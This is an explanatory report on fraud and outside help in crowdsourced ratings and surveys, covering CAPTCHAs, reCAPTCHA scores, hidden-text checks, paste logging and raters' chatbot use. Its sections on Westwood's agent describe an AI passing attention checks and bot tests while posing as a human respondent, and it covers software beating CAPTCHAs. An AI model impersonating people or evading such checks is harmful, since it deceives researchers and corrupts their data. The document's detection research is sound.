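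Requesters could test reading directly with a custom qualification and open the HIT to more countries. That would admit good raters whom a location filter excludes and remove one reason to fake an address. It would not prevent problems with shared accounts, because Mechanical Turk attached a passed test to the account, and someone other than the person who passed might do the rating.

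## CAPTCHAs as a test that the rater is human

Most of the bad data on Mechanical Turk seems to have come from people, many of them abroad, but requesters still had reason to worry about software. A program costs less to run than the lowest-paid worker earns, and its owner can run many copies. The usual defence was to make each visitor pass a CAPTCHA.

In early CAPTCHAs, visitors typed a few distorted letters. By 2014, automated tools were getting more than 99% of these right, according to *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023). Website owners moved on to other tasks, such as picking out objects in photographs, sliding a puzzle piece into place or turning an object the right way up. Some tests also began to analyse how visitors behaved on the page.

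All of these CAPTCHAs test only a few seconds of a visit. Someone who passes has done one small task or behaved like a person for a moment, and may still have 150 summaries to rate.

### How reCAPTCHA scores visitors

The most widely used CAPTCHA is Google's reCAPTCHA, which Searles and colleagues found on 68 of 200 popular websites. Version 2 shows a box that visitors tick to confirm they are not robots. Google's software lets some visitors through once they tick the box and gives the others an image puzzle. The website's owner can choose an easier or stricter setting but can't decide which visitors get a puzzle.

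reCAPTCHA version 3 runs in the background and produces a score from 0 to 1, with lower scores for behaviour that looks more like a program's. Researchers have to decide what score is too low, and they have made quite different choices.

Arts, van de Schoot and Meitinger (2024), in *A Bilingual Dataset for Testing Web Probing in the US and India*, surveyed Mechanical Turk workers about the environment. Everyone solved an image puzzle at the start, and reCAPTCHA version 3, which scores how likely a user is to be human, ran throughout. The researchers treated workers with scores below 0.3 as probably bots and those with scores above 0.7 as probably people. Because an unusual browser or disabled JavaScript could also produce a low score, they manually checked everyone with a missing score or one below 0.3, comparing their clicks and written answers with those of high scorers. They list no exclusions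 for low scores alone.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) screened participants much more strictly in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In one of their experiments, participants recruited through Prolific wrote instructions for a person or an AI system to report income on their behalf. The researchers used reCAPTCHA version 2 twice and version 3 in the background, and excluded everyone who scored below 0.7. The first study would have kept someone who scored 0.5 without any inspection, while this one would have excluded them automatically.

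A stricter cut-off catches more programs but also more people, and when programs are rare, most of the accounts it flags can be people. Suppose 20 of 1,000 accounts are programs, and a cut-off catches 90% of the programs and 3% of the people. It flags 18 programs and about 29 people. Checking by hand, as Arts and colleagues did, then makes sense if the survey collects enough to check. They had several written answers from each respondent. A requester with only ratings from 1 to 5 would have much less to go on.

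Köbis and colleagues removed 41 of 993 participants as probable bots, using a strict cut-off for the scores together with a hidden-text check. They removed far more, another 257, for giving nonsensical instructions, mostly because those participants had misunderstood the task.

### What CAPTCHAs caught on Mechanical Turk

The political scientists who audited their own Mechanical Turk studies in 2018 put a reCAPTCHA at the end of their two new surveys. In the August survey, six respondents answered everything up to the reCAPTCHA page and then stopped. Five of the six were using a VPS, so a check of IP addresses would have caught them anyway. Nobody stopped at that page in the September survey, but that survey had already turned away 241 respondents for failing both attention checks, and some of them could have been programs.

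Even the six may not all have been programs, because people also give up on CAPTCHAs. In a follow-up experiment by Searles and colleagues, 174 of the 574 people who started a paid study full of CAPTCHAs left before the end. Someone on the last page of a survey has more reason to persist, but an honest worker could still give up if the puzzle fails to load or keeps coming back.

The reCAPTCHA stopped at most six people. Among those who passed it, the surveys' other checks flagged the answers of 39 people in August and 185 in September.

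That is to be expected if the bad responses came from people. A CAPTCHA can be passed by a rater who gives every summary a 4, by someone who reads too little English to notice a missing "not", or by someone in Caracas using a rented server that appears to be in New York. The person who ran 57 accounts in the password study could have solved an image puzzle for each one in about 20 minutes.

Arts and colleagues screened respondents with a CAPTCHA puzzle at the start, a background score and a block on VPS connections. They still received 512 American responses after requesting 400 through Mechanical Turk, and could not tell where the extra 112 came from.

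### People and software on the same puzzles

Searles and colleagues measured how Mechanical Turk workers did on modern CAPTCHAs. In the main study, 1,000 workers each solved ten CAPTCHAs in random order. Half knew they were there to solve CAPTCHAs, while the other half thought they were testing account-creation forms and had to solve a CAPTCHA each time they submitted a form. A follow-up study of people who gave up added 400 workers, bringing the total to 14,000 solved CAPTCHAs.

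The researchers then compared the workers with the best results they could find in earlier papers on automated solvers.

| Type of CAPTCHA | People: seconds | People: accuracy | Software: seconds | Software: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA, tick box | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA, images | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCAPTCHA, images | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
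| Sliding puzzle | 28–30 | not known | 5.3 | 96% |

Software was more accurate than people wherever the researchers had figures for both, and it was usually faster. But the gap is less clear than it looks in the table. The human figures for the tick box match the shares of participants whom Google let through without an image puzzle, so they seem to reflect how suspicious Google was of participants more than how skilled the participants were. For distorted text, Searles and colleagues had no answer key, so they counted how often people given the same puzzle agreed. Much of the disagreement was over capitalization, and ignoring it raised overall agreement from 65% to 85%. The software results also came from different experiments, on versions of the puzzles that may have been easier.

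The table from Searles and colleagues weakens the case for treating a solved CAPTCHA as proof that a rater is human. They had relied partly on this reasoning when they said they were fairly confident that their sample was free of bots, because every participant had solved ten CAPTCHAs, which they thought would be harder for a program. They also cited evidence from 2018 that bots were rare on Mechanical Turk. More recently, *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data*, published in 2025, reports that advanced bots can now solve CAPTCHAs.

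CAPTCHAs also take up honest workers' time. Solving took about 27% longer on average when the CAPTCHA interrupted another task, and solving time rose by about 0.09 seconds with each year of age. A single puzzle at the start of a session hardly matters. But if a rater earns ten cents per summary and spends a minute on each, a 20-second puzzle before every summary would cut their pay from $6 an hour to $4.50.

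### An AI respondent that passes survey checks

AI agents that can operate a web browser are a newer problem than workers abroad. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built one to test whether it could pass as a survey respondent. Westwood gave the agent a new invented identity for each trial, with an age, education, income and home state. A language model then answered each question consistently with that identity and its earlier answers.

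Westwood's program took 20 attention checks 300 times each and made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. It never claimed anything impossible, such as having visited the moon. To detect programs, researchers sometimes set tasks that a language model can do and most people can't, such as reciting the US Constitution word for word. Westwood's program declined 97.7% of them. It was less convincing on geography, naming 75% of the state capitals, which Westwood considered unrealistically good for an ordinary respondent.

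Passing an attention check was fair evidence that a rater was human only while software read text badly, because a language model always processes the text. Westwood chose not to use the black-market services that solve CAPTCHAs, so the experiment doesn't measure how well a CAPTCHA would have stopped the program.

Westwood's results on close contests are the most worrying for comparisons of AI systems. In seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential election, which averaged about 1,600 respondents, between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate led. The ranking of two chatbots that divide raters almost evenly would be just as easy to reverse. This could happen without anyone intending it, because language models may favor certain kinds of writing, and many copies of one model would tend to favor the same kinds.

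### How common AI respondents are

Westwood showed that such a respondent is possible but said that nobody had precisely measured how common they were. The paper won a prize from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which published it, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026).

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) objected that completing a survey is much easier than staying on a recruitment platform undetected. An agent would need an account, a believable history and a device that didn't give it away, and it would have to keep this up over many studies. They also complained that Westwood had withheld the program's code, so others could not check the results. One of the five works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal rejected their reply. The distinction between completing a survey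 and staying on a platform is still a good one, but it is less reassuring about Mechanical Turk, where people bought and borrowed accounts that already had good histories.

In a study led by a Prolific researcher, the company's own detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). With only 124 people, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 3%. The study also covers only agents that Prolific chose to test, including one it had built.

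The best estimate so far comes from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), which compared seven platforms. The researchers first tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Some of the tests were useless, either because more than 16% of the people failed them or because the agents passed them almost every time. The researchers kept five: an analysis of typing, a set of questions too hard for most people, two hidden instructions, and the reCAPTCHA version 3 score.

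| Respondents | Number | Failed at least one of the first four tests | Failed at least one of the five, including reCAPTCHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 7.6% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.3% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 10.5% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 18.6% | 19.6% |
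| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 38.0% | 41.0% |

Adding reCAPTCHA to the other four tests caught only seven more of the 893 online respondents, though it may also have flagged many of the people those tests caught.

Mechanical Turk did far worse than any other platform. With 100 respondents, the 41% is uncertain by about ten points either way, but even the low end is well above the rest. It is less certain that 41% of the respondents were AI agents. The typing analysis alone flagged 37%, based on signs such as pasted text, too few keystrokes or an unnaturally even rhythm. Zhang and colleagues point out that people who paste text or look up answers could also fail. A worker running several accounts by hand might well paste the same comment into each, and others may copy a chatbot's reply.

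The flagged respondents changed the results. The survey asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, and the average rating was 2.33 in the Mechanical Turk sample and 0.86 among the people tested in person. Without the flagged responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average. This question probably exaggerates the problem, since people who use AI for surveys have a reason to approve of it. Flagged responses might have much less effect on a question about which of two summaries is clearer.

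Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, take the results as evidence that AI agents are already corrupting survey data, which is more than the tests can establish. But they illustrate the harm well with the example of an agent that answers questions about shampoo fluently and at length without ever having used any. Similarly, an agent could rate a synthetic voice 4 out of 5 for naturalness, and the requester would learn nothing about how it sounds to a person.

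Surveys that anyone can enter through a public link are more vulnerable to fake responses. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a September 2025 survey for which the researchers expected about 60 responses and had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had written most of them. Mechanical Turk at least required an account for each worker, which made it harder to submit that many fake responses.

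### Hidden text, pasting and false alarms

A hidden-text check puts an instruction on the page in the same colour as the background, so people don't see it but software that reads the page's underlying text does. Köbis and colleagues added one to a request for general feedback at the end of their survey. They asked the reader, in white text on a white background, to name hazelnut as their favourite ice cream flavour. A comment about the tax experiment that mentioned hazelnut ice cream very probably came from a program.

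A hidden instruction takes honest workers no time, and it works well against programs that follow whatever they read. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, warn that more advanced agents may recognise such instructions and ignore them. The check can also fail real people. For example, blind workers often use software that reads a page aloud, and it may read out the hidden instruction as if it were part of the question. In Zhang and colleagues' study, two of the 211 people tested in person failed only because of the two hidden instructions.

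Another approach is to record or block pasting. When Rilla and colleagues tracked copying and pasting on one page of a pilot study on Prolific, 45% of participants tried to do one or the other. Many of the answers read like a chatbot's, but some participants may have copied the question into a translator or pasted an answer they had drafted elsewhere, so the 45% is not a count of people using AI. Blocking the paste command also stops these participants, and someone determined to use a chatbot can still retype its answer.

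These methods also require the worker to type something. The typing analysis was Zhang and colleagues' most effective test, but it would be useless in a HIT where raters only click on a number. A requester could ask raters to explain some of their ratings, perhaps every tenth one, in a sentence, which would also help to expose people who hadn't read the text. This would take longer, and the requester should pay for the extra time.

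Combining several checks catches more programs but also wrongly flags more people. Among the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests. If these errors were random, a worker who took 50 studies with these tests would have about a 70% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. In practice, the errors probably affect the same people repeatedly, because someone whose browser produces a low reCAPTCHA score in one study will tend to get a low score in the next. Rilla and colleagues worry that honest participants who are repeatedly flagged will lose trust in researchers and put in less effort.

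On Mechanical Turk, a requester who rejected an honest worker's HIT because of a false alarm withheld the worker's pay and lowered their approval rate. Requesters could avoid this by paying everyone and leaving the suspicious ratings out of the analysis. If 1,000 honest workers each did one ten-cent HIT and 24 of them failed a test by mistake, paying those 24 would cost $2.88, including Amazon's fee.

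## Raters who used web search or ChatGPT

A rater who passes a CAPTCHA and reads English well can still get the answers from somewhere else. The web page that shows a rater two summaries can record clicks, keystrokes, pasted text and when the rater switches to another window, but not what is in that window. It also can't detect whether the rater is using a phone or getting help from a friend.

How much this matters depends on what the ratings are for. If researchers want to know whether a machine-written text fools people, or which of two answers people prefer, outside help spoils the measurement, because the ratings then partly reflect the output of a search engine or chatbot.

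When the task is checking facts, however, untrained raters who trust any fluent medical answer would probably do better if they looked things up. Some projects plan for this. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which trained models to predict which answers people prefer, gave its human annotators guidelines that covered both web search and language models. But if two of five raters look up a claim and the other three guess, their disagreement reflects differences in effort more than the text itself.

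### Looking up answers

Web search was a problem before chatbots. In their August 2018 survey, the political scientists who audited their own Mechanical Turk studies also asked four questions about American politics and told respondents not to look up the answers. Respondents with ordinary US connections spent an average of 30 seconds on them and got 2.7 right. VPS users spent 135 seconds and got 2.3 right. People with openly foreign addresses spent 81 seconds and got 2.76 right, but there were only 25 of them.

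The difference in time remained after the researchers adjusted for how long each person spent on the rest of the survey, so slow reading doesn't fully explain it. They took the difference as a sign of cheating. The evidence is indirect, because a timer records only how long the page stayed open, and someone filling in the survey from three accounts would also leave it open longer. But searching for answers would also explain why people abroad knew so much about American politics.

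Searching was a more direct threat to an experiment in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3. The experiment tested whether people could tell the model's news articles from real ones. The researchers took 25 headlines from newser.com and had models of eight sizes write an article of about 200 words for each. For each model, they recruited about 80 Americans through Positly, which kept a list of high-performing Mechanical Turk workers. Each participant read 25 articles, about half of them real, and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one.

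The real articles were online, so participants could identify them by searching for a sentence. Brown and colleagues told them not to do this and asked at the end whether they had. They excluded 97 of 718 people for failing an "internet check question", which was apparently this one. If so, the check caught only people who admitted to searching.

| Model that wrote the articles | Participants excluded | Accuracy of the rest |
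|---|---|---|
| Deliberately bad control | 7 of 76 | 86% |
| 125 million parameters | 7 of 80 | 76% |
| 350 million | 7 of 80 | 61% |
| 760 million | 24 of 81 | 68% |
| 1.3 billion | 14 of 79 | 62% |
| 2.7 billion | 11 of 80 | 62% |
| 6.7 billion | 5 of 76 | 60% |
| 13 billion | 13 of 81 | 55% |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 9 of 80 | 52% |

(Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size. Accuracy leaves out "I don't know" answers.)

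Raters' accuracy fell as the models grew, and for the largest model it was barely better than guessing. The main exception was the model with 760 million parameters, whose group also had by far the most raters excluded. Perhaps others in that group had searched the web and didn't say so.

Searching raises accuracy, so secret searching by participants can't explain why accuracy was as low as 52% for the largest model. If a tenth of the participants had looked up every article and the rest had guessed, average accuracy would have been 55%, just above the paper's margin of error of 49% to 54%.

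Careless clicking pulls accuracy towards 50%, so the experiment needed a control. A small model wrote the control articles, with settings chosen to make them bad, and participants identified 86% correctly. If a tenth of the participants clicked at random, the rest must have averaged 90%. The same amount of random clicking in the GPT-3 group would hardly change its 52%. Different people rated the two sets of articles, so the control shows only that workers from this source were mostly attentive. A second experiment with articles of about 500 words gave nearly the same results, 88% for the control and 52% for GPT-3. Neither experiment tested raters trained to spot GPT-3's writing.

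### Summaries written with ChatGPT

Unlike a search engine, a chatbot can do a worker's whole task. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated how many Mechanical Turk workers were using chatbots. Around 1 June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, they paid workers $1 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words. They expected this to take four minutes, which works out to $15 an hour. A worker who had ChatGPT do it in one minute would have earned $60 an hour.

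The task came from a 2019 study of how information gets lost as people pass it on, so the researchers already had summaries from before ChatGPT existed. They collected 48 new summaries from 44 workers and removed two duplicates, leaving 46.

The researchers then trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a language model wrote a text. Its examples of human writing were the 16 original abstracts and 128 summaries from the 2019 study. For examples of machine writing, they gave ChatGPT the workers' instructions and collected 320 summaries. The classifier labelled 99% of test summaries correctly, or 97% when the summaries were of abstracts absent from its training data. GPTZero, a commercial detector, identified only six of ten ChatGPT summaries.

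The published estimate of 33–46% comes from applying two cut-offs to the classifier's results. The classifier gave 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) a probability above 50%, and 15 of them (33%) a probability above 98%. The range leaves out the uncertainty from having so few summaries, which would widen it to 20–61%.

The researchers checked the classifier against their records of every keystroke and paste. Workers had pasted something into 41 of the 46 summaries, but pasting alone doesn't show that they used a chatbot, because many had pasted phrases from the abstract and rearranged them. So the researchers measured the longest passage that each pasted summary shared with its abstract. In 13 summaries that passage was less than a tenth as long as the abstract, and the classifier had marked ten of these as machine-written even at the stricter cut-off. Pasted text that doesn't come from the abstract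 probably came from a chatbot, although a worker could have drafted it in a word processor.

Workers typed the other five summaries directly into the box, and the classifier marked all five as human. This is encouraging, but five cases are too few to rule out a false-positive rate as high as about half.

All of this evidence comes from tasks that required workers to write. When a HIT asks for a 1-to-5 rating of a two-sentence translation, pasting the text into a chatbot would take longer than reading it. Comparing two 800-word stories is more like the summarising task, because reading both takes six or seven minutes and a chatbot can compare them in seconds. The 33–46% figure is therefore a poor guide to ratings in general, and the temptation to use a chatbot probably grows with the length of the text.

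### An experiment in prevention

The same group, with co-authors from Prolific and Microsoft, repeated the task on Prolific in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023). They first collected summaries from 168 workers without mentioning chatbots, and estimated that language models had written about a third of the summaries. Three weeks later, in July 2023, they randomly assigned 720 workers to nine versions of the task, which combined three ways of asking with three levels of difficulty in using a chatbot. One way of asking was an explicit ban, with a warning that the researchers would be monitoring.

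| Instruction | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Request to use one's own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Explicit ban on ChatGPT and other AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

The percentages are a similar classifier's estimates of language model use, each with a margin of error of around five points. The ban and an obstacle together cut use by almost half. Asking people to use their own words had no clear effect.

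Thirty-one workers left near-certain signs of using a chatbot, such as finishing impossibly fast or pasting text with the blank lines that ChatGPT's website added. Only 11 of them admitted using one, even though the researchers had promised that an honest answer would not affect their pay.

Checking the quality of the summaries would not have revealed ChatGPT use either. The summaries that looked machine-written kept 40% of the abstracts' key terms, compared with 31% for the others, so rewarding the best summaries would have favored workers who used ChatGPT.

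### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025, with US participants whose approval rates were above 98%. They flagged people who said they had used AI or who had repeatedly pasted in text from outside the survey, which came to 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk.

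Pasting alone accounted for 39 of the 41 flagged Mechanical Turk accounts, so the result does not depend on workers' self-reports. But 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related IP addresses, and some of their accounts may have belonged to the same person. The 84% is specific to this sample, since the comparison of seven platforms flagged only 37% of its Mechanical Turk workers by their typing.

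*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of AI use or other outsourced answers in about 9% of 928 Prolific participants, despite measures to deter it. These participants did much better than others on the studies' tasks but were less consistent on questionnaire scales. One explanation is that they used a chatbot for the writing and clicked through the scales carelessly.

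Xu and Malkin similarly found that only 67% of suspected AI users passed a multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 91% of other participants, although every chatbot the researchers tried got it right. The gap could reflect a difference between platforms, because nearly all the suspected users were on Mechanical Turk and nearly all the others were on Prolific. Still, a requester who finds a pasted comment has some reason to distrust the ratings next to it, even if the rater chose them without a chatbot.

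These studies all inferred chatbot use from text, typing or workers' own reports. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) measured it more directly, by matching the times in the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly. Of their 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, 12,564 overlapped with a message to ChatGPT. A language model labelled those exchanges, and by its labels ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in 7,100 submissions, or 1% of the total. The labels agreed fairly well with a researcher's on a sample of 100 (kappa 0.76).

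About 53% of the assisted submissions involved a choice, a rating or another fixed-format answer, so ChatGPT helped with such an answer in roughly one in 190 submissions. About 55% involved attitudes, preferences or evaluations, so some workers were using ChatGPT to answer questions that asked for their own opinions.

The 1% is an average over many kinds of study, including ones where a chatbot wouldn't have helped, so it doesn't contradict the higher figures for written answers. It may be too low, because three-quarters of these workers also used other chatbots, whose histories the researchers didn't have. It may also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT regularly.

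An average can also mislead a requester, because 21 of the 408 workers made 64% of the assisted submissions. If one of them joined a study that let a single worker rate 150 of 200 summaries, the chatbot's share of the ratings could be far above 1%.

Filtering by approval rate would not have kept these workers out, because researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions and 99.7% of the rest. They also paid for all 60 assisted submissions where the instructions had explicitly banned AI.

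### What each remedy misses

| Remedy | What it prevents or detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Asking workers not to use help | Use by people who thought it was allowed | Anyone willing to ignore the request |
| Blocking paste or showing text as an image | Quick transfer of text to and from a chatbot | Screenshots, phones and retyped answers |
| Logging keystrokes and pastes | Text that appears without typing | Clicked ratings, and help from a second device |
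| Time limits | Searching during short, quick questions | A chatbot's verdict on a text that takes minutes to read |
| Supplying the sources | The need to search for facts | A chatbot that reads the sources for the rater |
| Supervised or recorded sessions | Other windows on the rater's screen | Devices and people out of view |

Asking raters not to use AI takes almost no effort, so there is little reason to leave it out. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants to agree not to use AI, they flagged none of 50 for using it, compared with four of 50 without the request. This difference could easily be chance.

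Blocking paste can do harm because it removes one of the best signs of chatbot use, and workers who can't paste may submit something worse. When Xu and Malkin blocked paste for 51 Mechanical Turk workers, suspected AI use fell to around 28%, but 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Another 14% had no keystroke record, which suggests that they had tampered with the page's code.

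Blocking pasting may work better on other platforms. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot tried to copy or paste. In the main study, which blocked pasting, only 4.7% tried. But the main study also added CAPTCHAs and a hidden instruction, so the block may not explain the whole drop.

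Logging works well when it records pasted text, but much less well when it records only that a rater left the page. Xu and Malkin tested a rule that flagged anyone who switched windows at least as many times as there were open questions. The rule agreed with their main method for 80% of participants, but flagging nobody would have agreed for 77%, because the main method identified only 46 of the 199 participants as suspects.

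Requesters can also read the comments for signs of a chatbot, but this is not very reliable. In a survey of researchers, *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of the 100 who had collected free text from crowds reported seeing answers from language models, and most of the 44 had recognised them by their style. In an experiment in *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* (Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues, 2024), people correctly identified whether a person or a chatbot had written an answer 76% of the time, and the chatbots of 2026 write better than the ones in that experiment.

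A common quality filter removes people who finish too fast, but using web search or ChatGPT can make people slower. Suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's study took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, although the difference was not statistically significant. An upper time limit would have caught some of the people who spent 135 seconds on four political questions. For long texts, such a limit would be a mistake because it would pressure the raters who actually read them.

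For fact checking, the best option seems to be giving raters the sources, such as the full article for a summary or two reference pages for a medical answer. Raters then all work from the same evidence and have less reason to search. They mainly have to read carefully, which they can do without medical training if the reference pages are clear enough.

The strictest measure is to supervise raters as they work. Rilla and colleagues suggest live video sessions with spoken answers, and Xu and Malkin suggest screen recordings or the locked-down browsers that some universities use for exams. All of these intrude on workers' privacy, and live sessions are expensive. If a supervisor earns $20 an hour and watches one rater complete 60 ratings an hour, supervision adds 33 cents to the cost of a ten-cent rating. That may be acceptable for a few hundred ratings used to check a larger set.

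### When a language model helps to rate a language model

Outside help has a further cost when the text under review came from a language model. Suppose people like chatbots A and B equally, but a fifth of the raters paste both answers into a third chatbot, which picks A 70% of the time:

observed preference for A = 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.54

Adding more raters would not remove this shared error. If the raters consult A itself, the company that made A has in effect let its own product influence the ratings.

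If raters copy answers from the same model that researchers are testing as an LLM judge, the test partly compares the model with itself. Suppose the judge agrees with unaided raters on 70% of comparisons. If a fifth of the raters copy its answers, measured agreement rises to 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 100% = 76%, although its agreement with unaided raters is still 70%.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara had 410 Prolific workers sort quotations from community discussions by theme. Five workers labeled each quotation, and a majority vote decided each label. Some workers saw suggestions from the language models GPT-4 or Llama, and others worked alone. The suggestions significantly changed the final labels. The models also scored significantly higher when graded against the labels from workers who saw suggestions than against those from unaided workers.

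Workers given suggestions were no faster, but most groups of them felt more confident. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as workers without suggestions, so those checks would not have revealed the influence. Schroeder and colleagues gave the suggestions openly, and workers who seek out a chatbot themselves may follow it more or less closely than these workers did. But a requester who doesn't know about the help can't correct for it.

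A requester who collects only clicks can still look for copied ratings, using a method from *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025). The requester has a chatbot answer the same questions, then takes all those where it gave one particular answer. Within that set, the method measures how much more often two raters agree on the same question than on two different questions.

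Suppose the chatbot prefers answer A in 100 comparisons. Most people also prefer A in 60 of them but prefer B in the other 40, and a careful rater sides with the majority 80% of the time. The table shows how often another careful rater would give the same answer.

| Rater | Agreement on the same comparison | Agreement on two different comparisons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | 68% | 51% | 17 points |
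| Copies the chatbot | 56% | 56% | 0 |

The copier always answers A, so it doesn't matter which comparison the other rater sees. Two copiers would agree 100% of the time in both columns, so their difference would also be zero, even though they would have scored perfectly on ordinary agreement statistics.

The method worked well when Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested it on two sets of real labels with simulated cheaters. It needs workers who have each rated many items, and a chatbot whose answers resemble those of the chatbot the workers used. An honest rater with unusual tastes could score near zero. The method is much weaker against someone who reads both answers, asks a chatbot, and changes their mind only some of the time.

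## Stories rated by crowd workers and by English teachers

Raters who are human, read English well and work without outside help can still produce ratings that have little to do with the text. Short stories are a good test of this because someone who skims can submit the same scores as someone who reads every word. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, had Mechanical Turk workers and English teachers rate the same stories.

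### What 45 papers left out

Karpinska and colleagues surveyed 45 papers, published at leading computational linguistics conferences between 2018 and 2020, in which Mechanical Turk workers judged machine-written English such as stories, metaphors or puns. Thirty-five papers didn't report the workers' pay, 32 didn't report the required qualifications, and 14 didn't report the number of raters. Only 11 mentioned limiting the task to workers in English-speaking countries or testing workers' English.

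These gaps matter because nobody can repeat an evaluation without knowing who was allowed to take part, and the choice of workers affected which text scored higher. The ratings may still have been good, since a team may have used sensible filters without reporting them.

The most common design was a scale from 1 to 5 with labels only at the two ends. Teams most often used three raters per item, and most teams had workers rate machine-written text with no human-written text beside it.

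### The stories and the filters

Karpinska and colleagues copied this design. They took 200 prompts from a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to an opening idea. For each prompt, they used one story by a Reddit user and one by GPT-2, a language model released by OpenAI in 2019 that they had trained further on stories from the forum. They cut every story to at most 150 words.

Three workers rated each story for grammar, coherence (how well the sentences fit together), relevance to the prompt and likability. They earned 20 cents for a single story, or 35 cents for a human story and a GPT-2 story side by side. Each run of the task had new workers, who could rate as many stories as they wanted.

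The researchers first tried the filters on the human stories. Requiring a 90% approval rate and 1,000 approved HITs made little difference. The average coherence rating was 3.92 with no filter and 3.85 with both. Also limiting workers to English-speaking countries raised it to 4.11, and agreement improved but stayed low.

They then ran the task only for workers in other countries, with the same approval filters. Coherence fell to 3.45 and relevance to 3.25, and Krippendorff's alpha was no higher than 0.03 on any question. These workers had registered abroad openly, so the result is better evidence about honest workers in those countries than the 2018 studies of VPS users. But it was a single run, and workers in English-speaking countries agreed just as little on one of the three days described below.

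Workers in English-speaking countries rated GPT-2's stories significantly higher for grammar, coherence and relevance than workers elsewhere rated the human stories, so comparing scores across the two groups would have reversed the ranking of GPT-2's and human stories.

### The same task on three days

Karpinska and colleagues repeated the human-story task on three weekdays, starting at the same time of day and using all the filters. The table gives the average ratings from these runs and the later ones. The last column shows the lowest and highest alpha across the four questions.

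| Raters | Stories | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, day 1 | Human only | 4.00 | 4.11 | 3.71 | 3.37 | 0.11 to 0.27 |
| Workers, day 2 | Human only | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.71 | 3.73 | −0.04 to 0.02 |
| Workers, day 3 | Human only | 3.98 | 4.05 | 3.46 | 3.42 | 0.07 to 0.26 |
| Workers | GPT-2 only | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
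| Workers, side by side | Human | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 | 0.03 to 0.20 |
| Workers, side by side | GPT-2 | 3.82 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 | −0.04 to 0.10 |
| Teachers | Human | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 | −0.01 to 0.25 |
| Teachers | GPT-2 | 4.56 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 | −0.07 to 0.54 |

When workers saw only one kind of story, the result depended on which day's ratings were used. With day 1's ratings, the human stories scored significantly higher than GPT-2's on coherence and relevance. With day 2's, they scored significantly higher on relevance and likability, and with day 3's, only on coherence. Karpinska and colleagues conclude that the workers failed to distinguish the two kinds of story. That is slightly too strong, because the human stories scored significantly higher on at least one measure each day, though never by more than 0.31 points.

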